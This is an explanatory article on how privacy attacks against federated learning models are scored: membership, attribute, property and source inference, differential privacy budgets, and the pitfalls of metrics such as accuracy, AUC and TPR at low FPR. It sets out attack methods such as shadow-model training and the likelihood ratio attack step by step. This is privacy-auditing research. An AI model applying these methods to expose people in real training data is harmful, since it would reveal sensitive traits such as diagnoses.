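# Attack success rate as a measure of privacy risk in federated learning: membership and attribute inference scored against differential privacy budgets

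## Federated learning, differential privacy and inference attacks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) proposed it for phones, whose owners may not want their photos and typed messages on a company's server. Hospitals have an interest in it too, because privacy law often stops them from pooling patient records.

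Federated learning leaves training records with the participants who hold them, but the trained model still carries traces of those records. Someone with access to the model can try to guess who was in the data, or what was true of them. Many developers therefore add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one participant, can change the result. The strictness of the limit is expressed by a number, epsilon (ε), known as the privacy budget, with smaller values being stricter. To find out how much protection a given budget provides in practice, researchers attack their own models and report an attack success rate, the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct in a test the evaluator sets up.

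### One round of training

Suppose six hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. Every training record comes from a cancer ward. Each record contains the patient's age, sex, blood results, one genetic variant, and whether the patient was readmitted, but it has no field that names the disease.

A central server starts the round by choosing some or all of the hospitals (the clients) and sending them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own records by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of records and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and it moves the parameters a little the opposite way.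 After many such steps the client returns its new parameters, or just the difference from the old ones (the update). The server averages what comes back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

new model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (client k's model)

where nₖ is the number of records at client k and n is the total. A hospital with 8,000 records counts four times as much as one with 2,000. The next round starts from the average.

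The number of people whose data a client holds varies widely between projects. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, distinguish "cross-silo" training, in which a few organisations each hold a lot of data, from "cross-device" training, in which many phones each hold a little. A cross-silo client such as a hospital can hold data on thousands of patients, while a cross-device client usually holds data on one person.

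### What an attacker may try to guess

Membership inference is guessing whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose an insurer has a patient's record, including age and blood results, and wants to know whether it was among the six hospitals' records. Since those records all came from cancer wards, a correct "yes" reveals the diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) ran the first such attack on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. On a model they trained on Texas hospital-discharge records, more than 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

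In attribute inference, the attacker knows some of a person's data and guesses an unknown trait. Here the insurer has everything in the patient's record except the genetic variant. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes one method, in which the attacker tries each possible value of the missing field and keeps the one that best fits the model's behaviour on training data.

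Property inference is guessing a feature of a whole dataset or client, such as whether it contains a certain group. The insurer might want to know whether one of the six hospitals treats prisoners. The feature can be unrelated to the model's task. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues trained a model to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of health-care providers. From the model's updates, they could infer the reviewed doctor's specialty with perfect accuracy.

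A membership attack tries to tell whether a record was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). It can miss members or mislabel non-members, so scoring it takes two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, give the example of a test with 100 members and 100 non-members. An attacker who recognises all 100 members but also labels 30 non-members as members has a TPR of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.3.

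### Why the model gives anything away

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so it tends to end up lower than the loss on new records from the same population. This gap is called overfitting. If the hospitals' model gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct outcome for a patient in the training data, and 0.60 for a similar patient who was not, the usual logarithmic loss is about 0.05 for the first patient and 0.51 for the second. An attacker who knows the average training loss can call a record a member whenever its loss is below that average. Yeom and colleagues tested this crude rule among other attacks, and it did almost as well as the far more laborious attack of Shokri and colleagues.

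Shokri and colleagues inferred membership from a model's confidence values, the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using training data they chose themselves, so they knew which records were members (part of that data) and which were not. They then used the shadow models' confidence values to train another model to distinguish members from non-members, and applied it to the target.

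Both methods need only black-box access, meaning access to the model's outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the parameters and can compute anything from them, including gradients. Every participant in federated learning has white-box access, because clients must receive the model to train it.

White-box attacks can be much more accurate than black-box attacks. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that gradient descent pushes the gradient on each training record towards zero, which makes those records recognisable even when the model does well on new data. They attacked a publicly available image classifier with 82% accuracy on test images. A black-box attack was right 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while their white-box attack reached 74.3%. In a federated version, a participant who received only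 the combined updates reached 72.2%, and a server that received each client's update separately reached 79.2%. Seeing repeated updates helps the attacker because the same records shape them round after round.

A single update can also reveal a user's data without any statistical analysis. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote to their original proposal that, for a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They expected larger models and averaging over many clients to make attacks harder, though not impossible.

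Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make an attack work, but that an attack can also work with little overfitting. Good performance on new data therefore does not prove that a model protects privacy.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy does not depend on any particular attack. The standard definition, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it, concerns a randomised procedure M, which here is the whole of training. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

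Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ by one unit of whatever the privacy guarantee protects. Abadi and colleagues define the unit as one training example, which is present in one dataset and absent from the other. Yeom and colleagues keep the dataset size fixed and replace one record with another. In federated learning, the unit may also be all the data one client holds, which gives client-level instead of record-level privacy. The formula is the same in each case, but a budget of 3 for one patient's record is a very different guarantee from a budget of 3 for an entire hospital's data.

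Suppose the finished model could lead the insurer to decide that a certain patient had cancer. Adding that patient's record to the data can multiply the probability of this outcome, or any other, by at most e^ε, give or take δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10. Jayaraman and Evans point out that at ε = 10, an output with a probability of 0.0001 without the record could have a probability of 0.9999 with it. Delta is a small slack term, loosely the chance that the ε limit fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

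The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever anyone later does with the model. But it applies only to the difference between training with the record and training without it, so the model can still reveal general patterns. If the hospitals' model shows that a certain blood pattern goes with a certain genetic variant, anyone can apply that to a patient who was never in the data.

### One step of DP-SGD

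The usual way to meet the definition of differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues described. At each step, the trainer draws a random group of records, computes a separate gradient for each one, and then performs three more operations.

1. Clip. Any gradient longer than a threshold C shrinks to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 does not change.
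2. Add noise. The trainer sums the clipped gradients and adds an independent random number to every coordinate, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
3. Average. The trainer divides the noisy sum by the size of the group, L, and moves the parameters a small step against the result.

As one formula, with ḡᵢ for the clipped gradient of record i:

noisy gradient = (1/L) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I))

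Clipping has to come before noise is added, because a raw gradient can be of any length and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide an unusual patient. After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise is set in proportion to C. Clipping and noise reduce accuracy because they distort the signal from every record, including those that no one would have attacked.

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting procedure adds up the total. In federated learning, each client can add noise to its update before sending it (local noise), or a server that the clients trust can add noise to the aggregate (central noise).

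### Attack scores beside privacy budgets

Researchers who combine these methods often end their papers with an experiment in which they train the same model under several privacy budgets, attack each version and report the scores alongside ε. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026) did this in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* for a language model that six clients trained together. Without differential privacy, their three membership attacks had success rates of up to 0.61. At budgets of 9, 6 and 3, all three had success rates of about 0.5, the level of random guessing.

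*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) tests MindChat, a counselling chatbot, in a similar experiment. Two clients trained the model on counselling dialogues, each adding noise to its own updates. The scores below are AUC values, which give the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 again means guessing. The loss attack uses the loss on each dialogue, the min-k attack uses the least likely words in it, and the zlib attack also considers how well the text compresses.

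| Privacy budget | Loss attack | Min-k attack | Zlib attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.7245 | 0.6945 | 0.5672 |
| ε = 3 | 0.7186 | 0.6864 | 0.5646 |
| ε = 5 | 0.7254 | 0.6972 | 0.5675 |
| ε = 7 | 0.7246 | 0.6929 | 0.5666 |
| No differential privacy | 0.7374 | 0.6920 | 0.5712 |

The scores hardly change. The paper concludes that noise lowered the score under all three attacks, but under the min-k attack, three of the four noisy models score slightly higher than the model without noise.

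A budget of 9 reduced the attacks of Tran and colleagues to random guessing, while a budget of 1, nominally far stricter, left the loss attack on MindChat at 0.72. These results do not show that 9 protects better than 1, partly because the experiments measure attack success differently. Tran and colleagues count correct guesses, whereas the MindChat figures measure how well an attack ranks members above non-members. *FedXDS* (2026), another federated-learning paper, reports recall, which is the TPR alone. The attacker in Jayaraman and Evans's example has perfect recall, though only 85% of the guesses are right.

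An attack's success rate should be compared with the accuracy of guessing without the model. For membership inference, that baseline is 50% when the test contains equal numbers of members and non-members. For attribute inference, the baseline depends on how common the attribute is. If 80% of patients carry a genetic variant, an insurer can be right 80% of the time by guessing that every patient carries it.

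A differential privacy guarantee may not cover what the attacker is trying to infer. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) had each client train with DP-SGD, which protects single records. At ε = 8.6, the accuracy of one membership attack by a participant fell from 75% to 55%. A property attack on a different model, at ε = 10.7, scored about as well as it had with no noise. Melis and colleagues had already explained why such attacks can still work. A record-level guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about one record, but not what they can learn about a property of a whole group of records.

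## What an attack success rate counts

### The membership game

An evaluator can score a membership attack only on records of known status. The usual test follows a game that Yeom and colleagues defined:

1. The evaluator draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The evaluator flips a fair coin. On heads, the evaluator picks a random record from the training set, and on tails, a random record from the whole population.
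3. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and knowledge of what the population looks like, but not the result of the coin flip.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member". A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

Over many rounds, the average score approaches the probability of a correct guess. Half the rounds involve a member, which the attacker recognises with probability TPR. The other half involve a non-member, which the attacker correctly clears with probability 1 − FPR. So

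Pr(correct) = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR)

The difference TPR − FPR is the attacker's advantage, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect attack.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker can't tell from the record alone how the coin landed. Any advantage must come from the model. A careless test can draw the two groups from different populations. If the six hospitals trained on patients from 2022 and the evaluator took non-members from 2025, an attacker could separate the groups by a blood test introduced in between, without using the model.

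When the coin lands tails, Yeom and colleagues draw the record from the whole population, so it may occasionally be a training record too. They avoided drawing only from people outside the training set because some kinds of record are more likely than others to have been sampled for training, which would give the attacker a hint. Most later versions of the game exclude training records, but in a large population the two versions hardly differ.

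Evaluators rarely train a new model for each round. They split a pool of records, train on one part, and attack every record in both. In *DIME*, a paper on attacking image generators, Do and Alabi (2026) stress that the labels on this split exist only for the evaluation. A real attacker has a single record without a label.

The federated version must also define whose data counts. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) counts a record as a member if any client trained on it. The attacker can query the final shared model and knows the training algorithm, the architecture and the number of clients, but not which client held the record. The paper reports attack accuracy and advantage, and treats smaller values as more private. In a balanced test, each can be computed from the other, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

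### Several scores under one name

Papers use "attack success rate" for at least four quantities. Two of these are plain accuracy, which is the share of all guesses that are correct, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR regardless of how many members and non-members are in the test.

The other two exist because most attacks first give each record a number, such as its loss, and turn it into a guess by comparing it with a threshold. Every threshold τ has its own TPR and FPR. Do and Alabi define attack success rate as the best balanced accuracy at any threshold:

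ASR = max over τ of ½ · (TPR(τ) + 1 − FPR(τ))

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it.

| Score | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, equal numbers of members and non-members | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 |
| Best balanced accuracy at any threshold | 2 × score − 1, the largest advantage at any threshold |
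| AUC | No exact conversion |

The attacker in the earlier example recognises all 100 members and wrongly labels 30 of 100 non-members as members. The advantage is 0.7, and plain and balanced accuracy are both 85%. If the test had 900 non-members instead and the attacker mislabelled the same 30% of them, balanced accuracy would stay at 85%, but plain accuracy would fall to 73%, because 270 of the 1,000 guesses would be wrong.

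AUC only gives a range for the advantage. If the largest advantage at any threshold is A, the ROC curve never rises more than A above the diagonal that represents guessing, so the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − A)²/2. If the curve is also concave, the AUC is at least ½ + A/2. The loss attack on MindChat at ε = 1 had an AUC of 0.7245, which corresponds to a best balanced accuracy between 0.63 and 0.72. The lower end of that range is close to the 0.61 accuracy that Tran and colleagues measured on a model with no differential privacy. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* nevertheless describes its AUC results as an "attack success rate".

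Accuracy at one threshold can also miss a signal that the ROC curve shows. At a budget of 9, all three attacks by Tran and colleagues had an accuracy of about 0.5, but the ROC curve of their loss attack stood apart from its curves at budgets of 6 and 3, which lay close to the diagonal. An attack can rank members above non-members and still score 50% if its threshold is so lenient that it labels nearly everyone a member.

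Recall alone ignores false positives. According to figures compiled in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), Yeom and colleagues' loss attack found 99% of the members in one test on images of handwritten digits, but it also labelled about 97% of the non-members as members. Its balanced accuracy was about 51%.

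### Chance level

Chance level, the score reached without using the model, is 50% for balanced accuracy and AUC in any test. For plain accuracy, it is the share of the larger group. If 90% of the test records are non-members, answering "non-member" every time scores 90%, so an attack that scores 85% does worse than chance. MindChat's evaluation also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve shows how precision, the share of records labelled as members that really are members, changes as the attack finds more members. Chance level for that area is the share of members in the test.

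Federated learning also allows an attack with more than two possible answers. In *Source Inference Attacks* (2023), the attacker is the server, which already knows that a record was in the training data and tries to identify the client that held it. The server computes the loss of each client's model on the record and picks the client whose model has the lowest loss. With K equally likely clients, random guessing is right 1/K of the time, or 17% for six hospitals. A success rate of 40% would be poor in a membership test, but with six hospitals it would be more than twice the chance rate.

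The paper derives the chance level from a formula for the probability that client k held the record. Leaving out an average over what the attacker does not know about the other records, it is

P(client k) = σ(g + log(λ / (1 − λ))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here λ is the probability, before seeing any model, that client k holds the record, and g measures how much lower client k's loss is than the typical loss of models that were not trained on the record. If client k's model does no better than the others, g is zero and the formula gives λ. With six clients, g has to reach about 1.6 before client k is as likely to hold the record as all the others together.

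The chance level is higher when clients hold unequal numbers of records. If one hospital holds 8,000 of 20,000 records and the evaluator draws test records at random from all 20,000, an attacker who always names that hospital will be right 40% of the time.

A score at chance level means that one particular attack failed. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) re-tested two defences whose inventors had reported attack accuracies between 50.1% and 51.6%. One of the defences, MemGuard, adds noise to a model's outputs, chosen so that a neural network trained to spot members returns exactly 0.5, or "undecided". Song and Mittal instead compared simple quantities, such as the model's confidence in the correct answer, with a separate threshold for each class of record. Accuracy rose to between 58.6% and 74.2%. The defended models still leaked membership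 information, which the original attacks were too weak, or too easy to fool, to detect.

### Who chooses the threshold

Choosing an attack's threshold on the same labelled records used to score it biases its balanced accuracy upward. Suppose an attack assigns every record a random number. With a threshold fixed in advance, its balanced accuracy averages 50%. If the evaluator tries every threshold on the test records and keeps the best, the result cannot fall below 50%, because a threshold that labels every record a member already scores that much. Chance raises the average to about 54% on a test with 100 members and 100 non-members, and to 51.4% with 1,000 of each. Any measure that takes the maximum over thresholds, such as Do and Alabi's definition, therefore has a chance level slightly above 50% in a finite test. They also describe setting thresholds on separate calibration data, which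 removes this bias.

A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but the evaluator still knows the true labels, which the attacker does not. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two modes of evaluation. In "audit mode", the evaluator uses the true labels to tune the attack and measure the most that this kind of attack could extract. In "attack mode", the attacker has only other data from the same population and must tune the attack on models trained with it. Both modes are legitimate, but they measure different things, and Chen and colleagues note that some well-known attacks were designed for one and some for the other. Comparing the published scores of these attacks can therefore mislead.

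Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how an attacker can choose a threshold without knowing which records the target was trained on. The attacker trains a model on similar data, where membership is known, finds the threshold that works best there, and applies it to the target. They tested this with the loss attack on a model trained on shopping records. The original rule, which uses the average training loss as its threshold, had an advantage of 33.8% (67% balanced accuracy). A threshold chosen on the attacker's own model raised the advantage to 61.9% (81% balanced accuracy) with the same target and signal. A poor threshold can therefore understate a leak, and the error can be as large as the overstatement from an unrealistic threshold.

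Thresholds do not always transfer so well. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) studied a strong attack that trains shadow models, 256 in their tests, with and without each record, then checks which group the target model's confidence resembles more. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. When they set the threshold using the target model's own labelled records, the attack produced no false positives. When they set it using the shadow models, the FPR on one image classifier averaged 0.033%, about 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between target models. They had trained this classifier with standard measures against overfitting, which left members and non-members with similar confidence values, so a small error in the threshold mattered more.

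### How many accusations are right

An FPR of 0.033% still sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how many non-members the attacker considers, and a balanced test hides this by assuming that half of all candidates are members. Jayaraman and colleagues changed the game so that the coin lands on "member" with probability p. The share of accusations that are right, known as precision or positive predictive value, is then

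precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Suppose an insurer checks 100,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 were in the hospitals' training data, so p is 1%. The table compares two attacks the insurer might use.

| | TPR 60%, FPR 40% | TPR 2%, FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Members accused | 600 | 20 |
| Non-members accused | 39,600 | about 10 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 1.5% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 51% |

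If an insurer acted on the attack with a TPR of 60%, about 98 or 99 of every 100 accusations would be wrong, whereas two thirds of the accusations from the attack with a TPR of 2% are right. Yet the first attack has clearly higher balanced accuracy, and the second barely beats a coin flip on that measure.

Balanced accuracy depends on the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), while precision depends on their ratio. When an attack labels someone a member, the odds that they are one are multiplied by TPR/FPR. If those odds were 1 to 99 before the attack, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% multiply them by 1.5, while a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.01% multiply them by 200, to about 2 to 1.

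Jayaraman and colleagues found the same pattern on shopping records. The loss attack's best precision was 73.0% with equal numbers of members and non-members, but 21.2% with ten non-members for every member. They also built an attack, Morgan, which labels a record a member only if its loss falls within a certain range and usually rises when the attacker adds a little random noise to the record. Morgan checks for this rise because training tends to leave its records near a low point of the loss. Its precision was 98.0% in the balanced test and 97.5% at ten to one. But it identified only around ten of the 10,000 members in the balanced test, so its advantage there was 0.1% and its accuracy about 50.05%, barely better than guessing despite its high precision.

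The base rate also affected the precision of Jebreel and Sánchez's attack on the better-trained classifier. With thresholds from shadow models, precision fell from 90.9% when 10% of candidates were members to 66.5% when 1% were. The base rate made little difference on heavily overfitted classifiers.

The evaluator cannot determine p from the model, because p is the share of members on the attacker's list of candidates. In an example from Jayaraman and colleagues, the training data come from patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city. The value of p is much higher for an attacker who already knows that a person was in the hospital at that time. A precision figure means little unless the paper states the p used to calculate it.

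Which score matters most also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy when false accusations and missed members are about equally harmful. A copyright owner looking for works in a training set may accept many false alarms to avoid missing any. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) object to accuracy for privacy tests because it gives the attacker as much credit for recognising non-members as for recognising members, although the attack aims only to find members. As many recent papers do, they report TPR at a very low FPR instead.

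### Whether membership inference is a realistic harm

Besides correcting the scores, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that membership inference is a weak threat in realistic conditions, and that developers who use it to measure privacy will add too much noise and lose accuracy for little benefit. Their argument has five premises.

1. An attack threatens privacy only if it reveals something new about a person, with certainty or close to it.
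2. If the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker cannot be certain. Someone else with the same known details might be the person in the data, so the target can plausibly deny it.
3. If the data cover the whole population, as a census does, everyone is a member and there is nothing left to infer.
4. Membership reveals a hidden trait only if all the records that match what the attacker knows share the same value of that trait. The attacker's supposed knowledge must also be plausible.
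5. The attack must work on a model that someone would really deploy, and at a reasonable cost.

They call the conflict between incomplete and complete data the "membership paradox". No improvement in attack technique could remove it.

For the fifth premise, they reviewed 13 prominent black-box attacks, which their inventors had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They counted a model as overfitted if its accuracy on training data exceeded its accuracy on new data by more than ten percentage points. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 27 involved overfitted models. In 38 of 50 combinations, the model's accuracy was more than 5% below the best known result for the task, although some of this gap comes from comparing older models with later records. The attack was reliable in only 16 of the 61 combinations, where they defined reliable as a precision of at least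 95% when 10% of candidates are members. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation, mostly because they required several extra models. No attack met all the conditions. One came close on handwritten digits, but it needed 50 extra models and identified only one member.

Experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez support the point about deployment. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, measures against overfitting lowered the AUC of their strong attack from 76% to 66%, and starting from a model pretrained on other images lowered it to 57%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. A developer could therefore remove much of the measured leak and get a more accurate model without differential privacy, but would have no guarantee against a different attack.

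The membership paradox is less convincing when membership is itself the secret. The six hospitals hold records of only some cancer patients, so nobody can assume that a given patient is among them. If the insurer has a patient's age, sex and full blood results, anyone else's record is unlikely to match. A correct "yes" then reveals the diagnosis, even though the data do not cover every cancer patient. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that if a sensitive trait determines who goes into which dataset, learning that someone belongs to one of them is already a violation. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can be sensitive in this way, as in addiction treatment programmes, but they still hold that disclosure is certain only if the data are complete.

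The demand for near-certainty is also questionable. Those who make it acknowledge that less reliable guesses may provide leads for further investigation. An insurer does not need proof to raise a premium, and a 67% chance that someone has cancer may be enough. The third of the guesses that are wrong would then harm people whose data the hospitals never used.

Membership attacks can also be worth running where membership itself is harmless, because they can expose leaks that allow more serious attacks, such as the reconstruction of training records. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* describes them as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and so the easiest way to find such leaks. Yeom and colleagues proved that if an attacker can infer a missing trait better for people in the training data than for other people, the attacker can use that ability to infer membership.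 They had no comparable result for turning a membership attack into trait inference. A successful membership attack is therefore a useful warning, but it may reveal a leak that nobody could use for anything worse. This supports the complaint of Jebreel and colleagues about developers who read the score as a measure of harm.

Their review also leaves out the attackers that matter most in federated learning, the clients, who can see the model's parameters. It covers only black-box attacks, partly because outsiders can seldom see the parameters and partly because earlier work had found that the loss alone gives an attacker most of the useful information. Researchers disagree about how much seeing the parameters helps an attacker. Song and Mittal found that the white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues had only a limited advantage over their own simple black-box tests.

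## Why an average can hide fully exposed records

Two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different threats. Suppose attack A always recognises a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but B is practically useless, while A is a serious danger to the users it recognises. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy.

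They found a similar problem in a real attack. The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Yet only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, were members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were. The attack could reliably identify some images that were not in the training data, but none that were.

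### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss attack fails in this way because it applies one threshold to every record. Some records are so typical that a model predicts them well without having trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) instead calibrates its test to each record. For one record, it works as follows.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data. Half of these samples include the record (the IN models) and half do not (the OUT models).
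2. The attacker asks each shadow model for p, the probability it gives to the record's correct answer, and converts it to a score, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the IN models and another to the scores from the OUT models. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
4. The attacker computes the target model's score on the record and divides the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve. If this likelihood ratio, Λ, exceeds a threshold, the attacker labels the record a member.

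Step 2 is necessary because raw probabilities bunch up near 0 or 1, while the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. The ratio in step 4 comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that when choosing between two explanations of an observation, no test finds more true positives at the same false-positive rate than one based on this ratio. LiRA only approximates that test because it uses a single number from the model and assumes the shape of the curves.

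Suppose the insurer applies LiRA to two patients of the six hospitals, and all four bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Unusual patient | Typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, IN models | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Mean score, OUT models | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Target model's probability for the correct outcome | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Target model's score | 2.94 | 3.89 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 76 | 0.96 |

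The loss attack would rank the typical patient as more likely to be a member, because that patient's loss is lower. Under LiRA, the typical patient's low loss is no evidence of membership, because any model predicts that patient well. The unusual patient's loss is strong evidence, because models trained without that record do much worse on it.

The attacker can use the same shadow models for every record in a pool by training each model on a random half of the pool, so that each record is in about half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models in most tests. They also describe an offline version that needs less computation. It uses only OUT models, which are trained without the target record, and checks whether the target's score is surprisingly high for a non-member. The attacker can train these models before choosing a target. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's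 TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models.

### Counting only confident identifications

Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that this region is visible. They considered an attack successful if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset, but not if it is only slightly better than guessing about everyone. AUC obscures this difference because more than half of it can come from thresholds at which the attacker wrongly labels most non-members as members. They preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because these rates don't depend on how common members are among the candidates.

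The choice of score changes which attacks look strong. The table shows some of these attacks' results on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about outliers.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
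| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest accuracy in the table, yet at an FPR of 0.1% it finds more members than any attack except LiRA. LiRA leads in accuracy by only about four percentage points, but its TPR at that FPR is nearly four times the next highest.

### Attacks since LiRA

LiRA is still the usual benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Much of the later work aims to reduce the computation it requires. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours, but large models require far more computation. Jebreel and colleagues consider LiRA too computationally demanding for most realistic scenarios.

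RMIA, a 2024 attack, needs far fewer models. It compares the target record with many other records from the population and uses a few reference models to allow for how hard each record is to predict (*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, 2026). Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, ran it against two public chest X-ray models. They trained no models themselves and used one existing X-ray model as the reference. The attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, but the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may have affected these scores. Knolle and colleagues note that a real attacker would often face such differences too.

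Other attacks are designed to be more accurate. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that works in rounds. After each round, it adds the records it has confidently identified as members to the shadow models' training data, removes those it has identified as non-members, and trains new shadow models. Another method from 2025 trains shadow models to imitate the target more closely, and its inventors reported better results than LiRA on image classifiers. However, Jebreel and Sánchez argue that newer attacks such as RMIA do not beat LiRA if the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models.

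Every client in federated learning has white-box access to the model, which makes further attacks possible. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activity inside the target model as the candidate image does. It then runs an existing white-box attack on this synthetic image instead of the original. This raised AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, and at an FPR of 1% the TPR was more than ten times that of strong earlier attacks. A model can therefore look almost safe under one white-box attack and leak heavily under another. The comparison was with other white-box attacks, so it doesn't show how far the method would outperform LiRA.

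### Name and shame

Averages can still mislead when the attack is stronger. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object that even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is an average, because it measures the share of all members that an attacker can identify. A low average does not help a person whose own record leaks.

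They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one person in advance and publishes a 1 if that person is in the training data and a 0 if not. It reveals nothing about anyone else. That one person has no privacy at all, yet in a test on a dataset D, of which a random half are members, any attack satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the test. When the exposed person is a member, they are one of |D|/2 members, so recognising them adds at most 2/|D| to the TPR. They are a member in only half of all random splits, which makes the average gain about 1/|D|.

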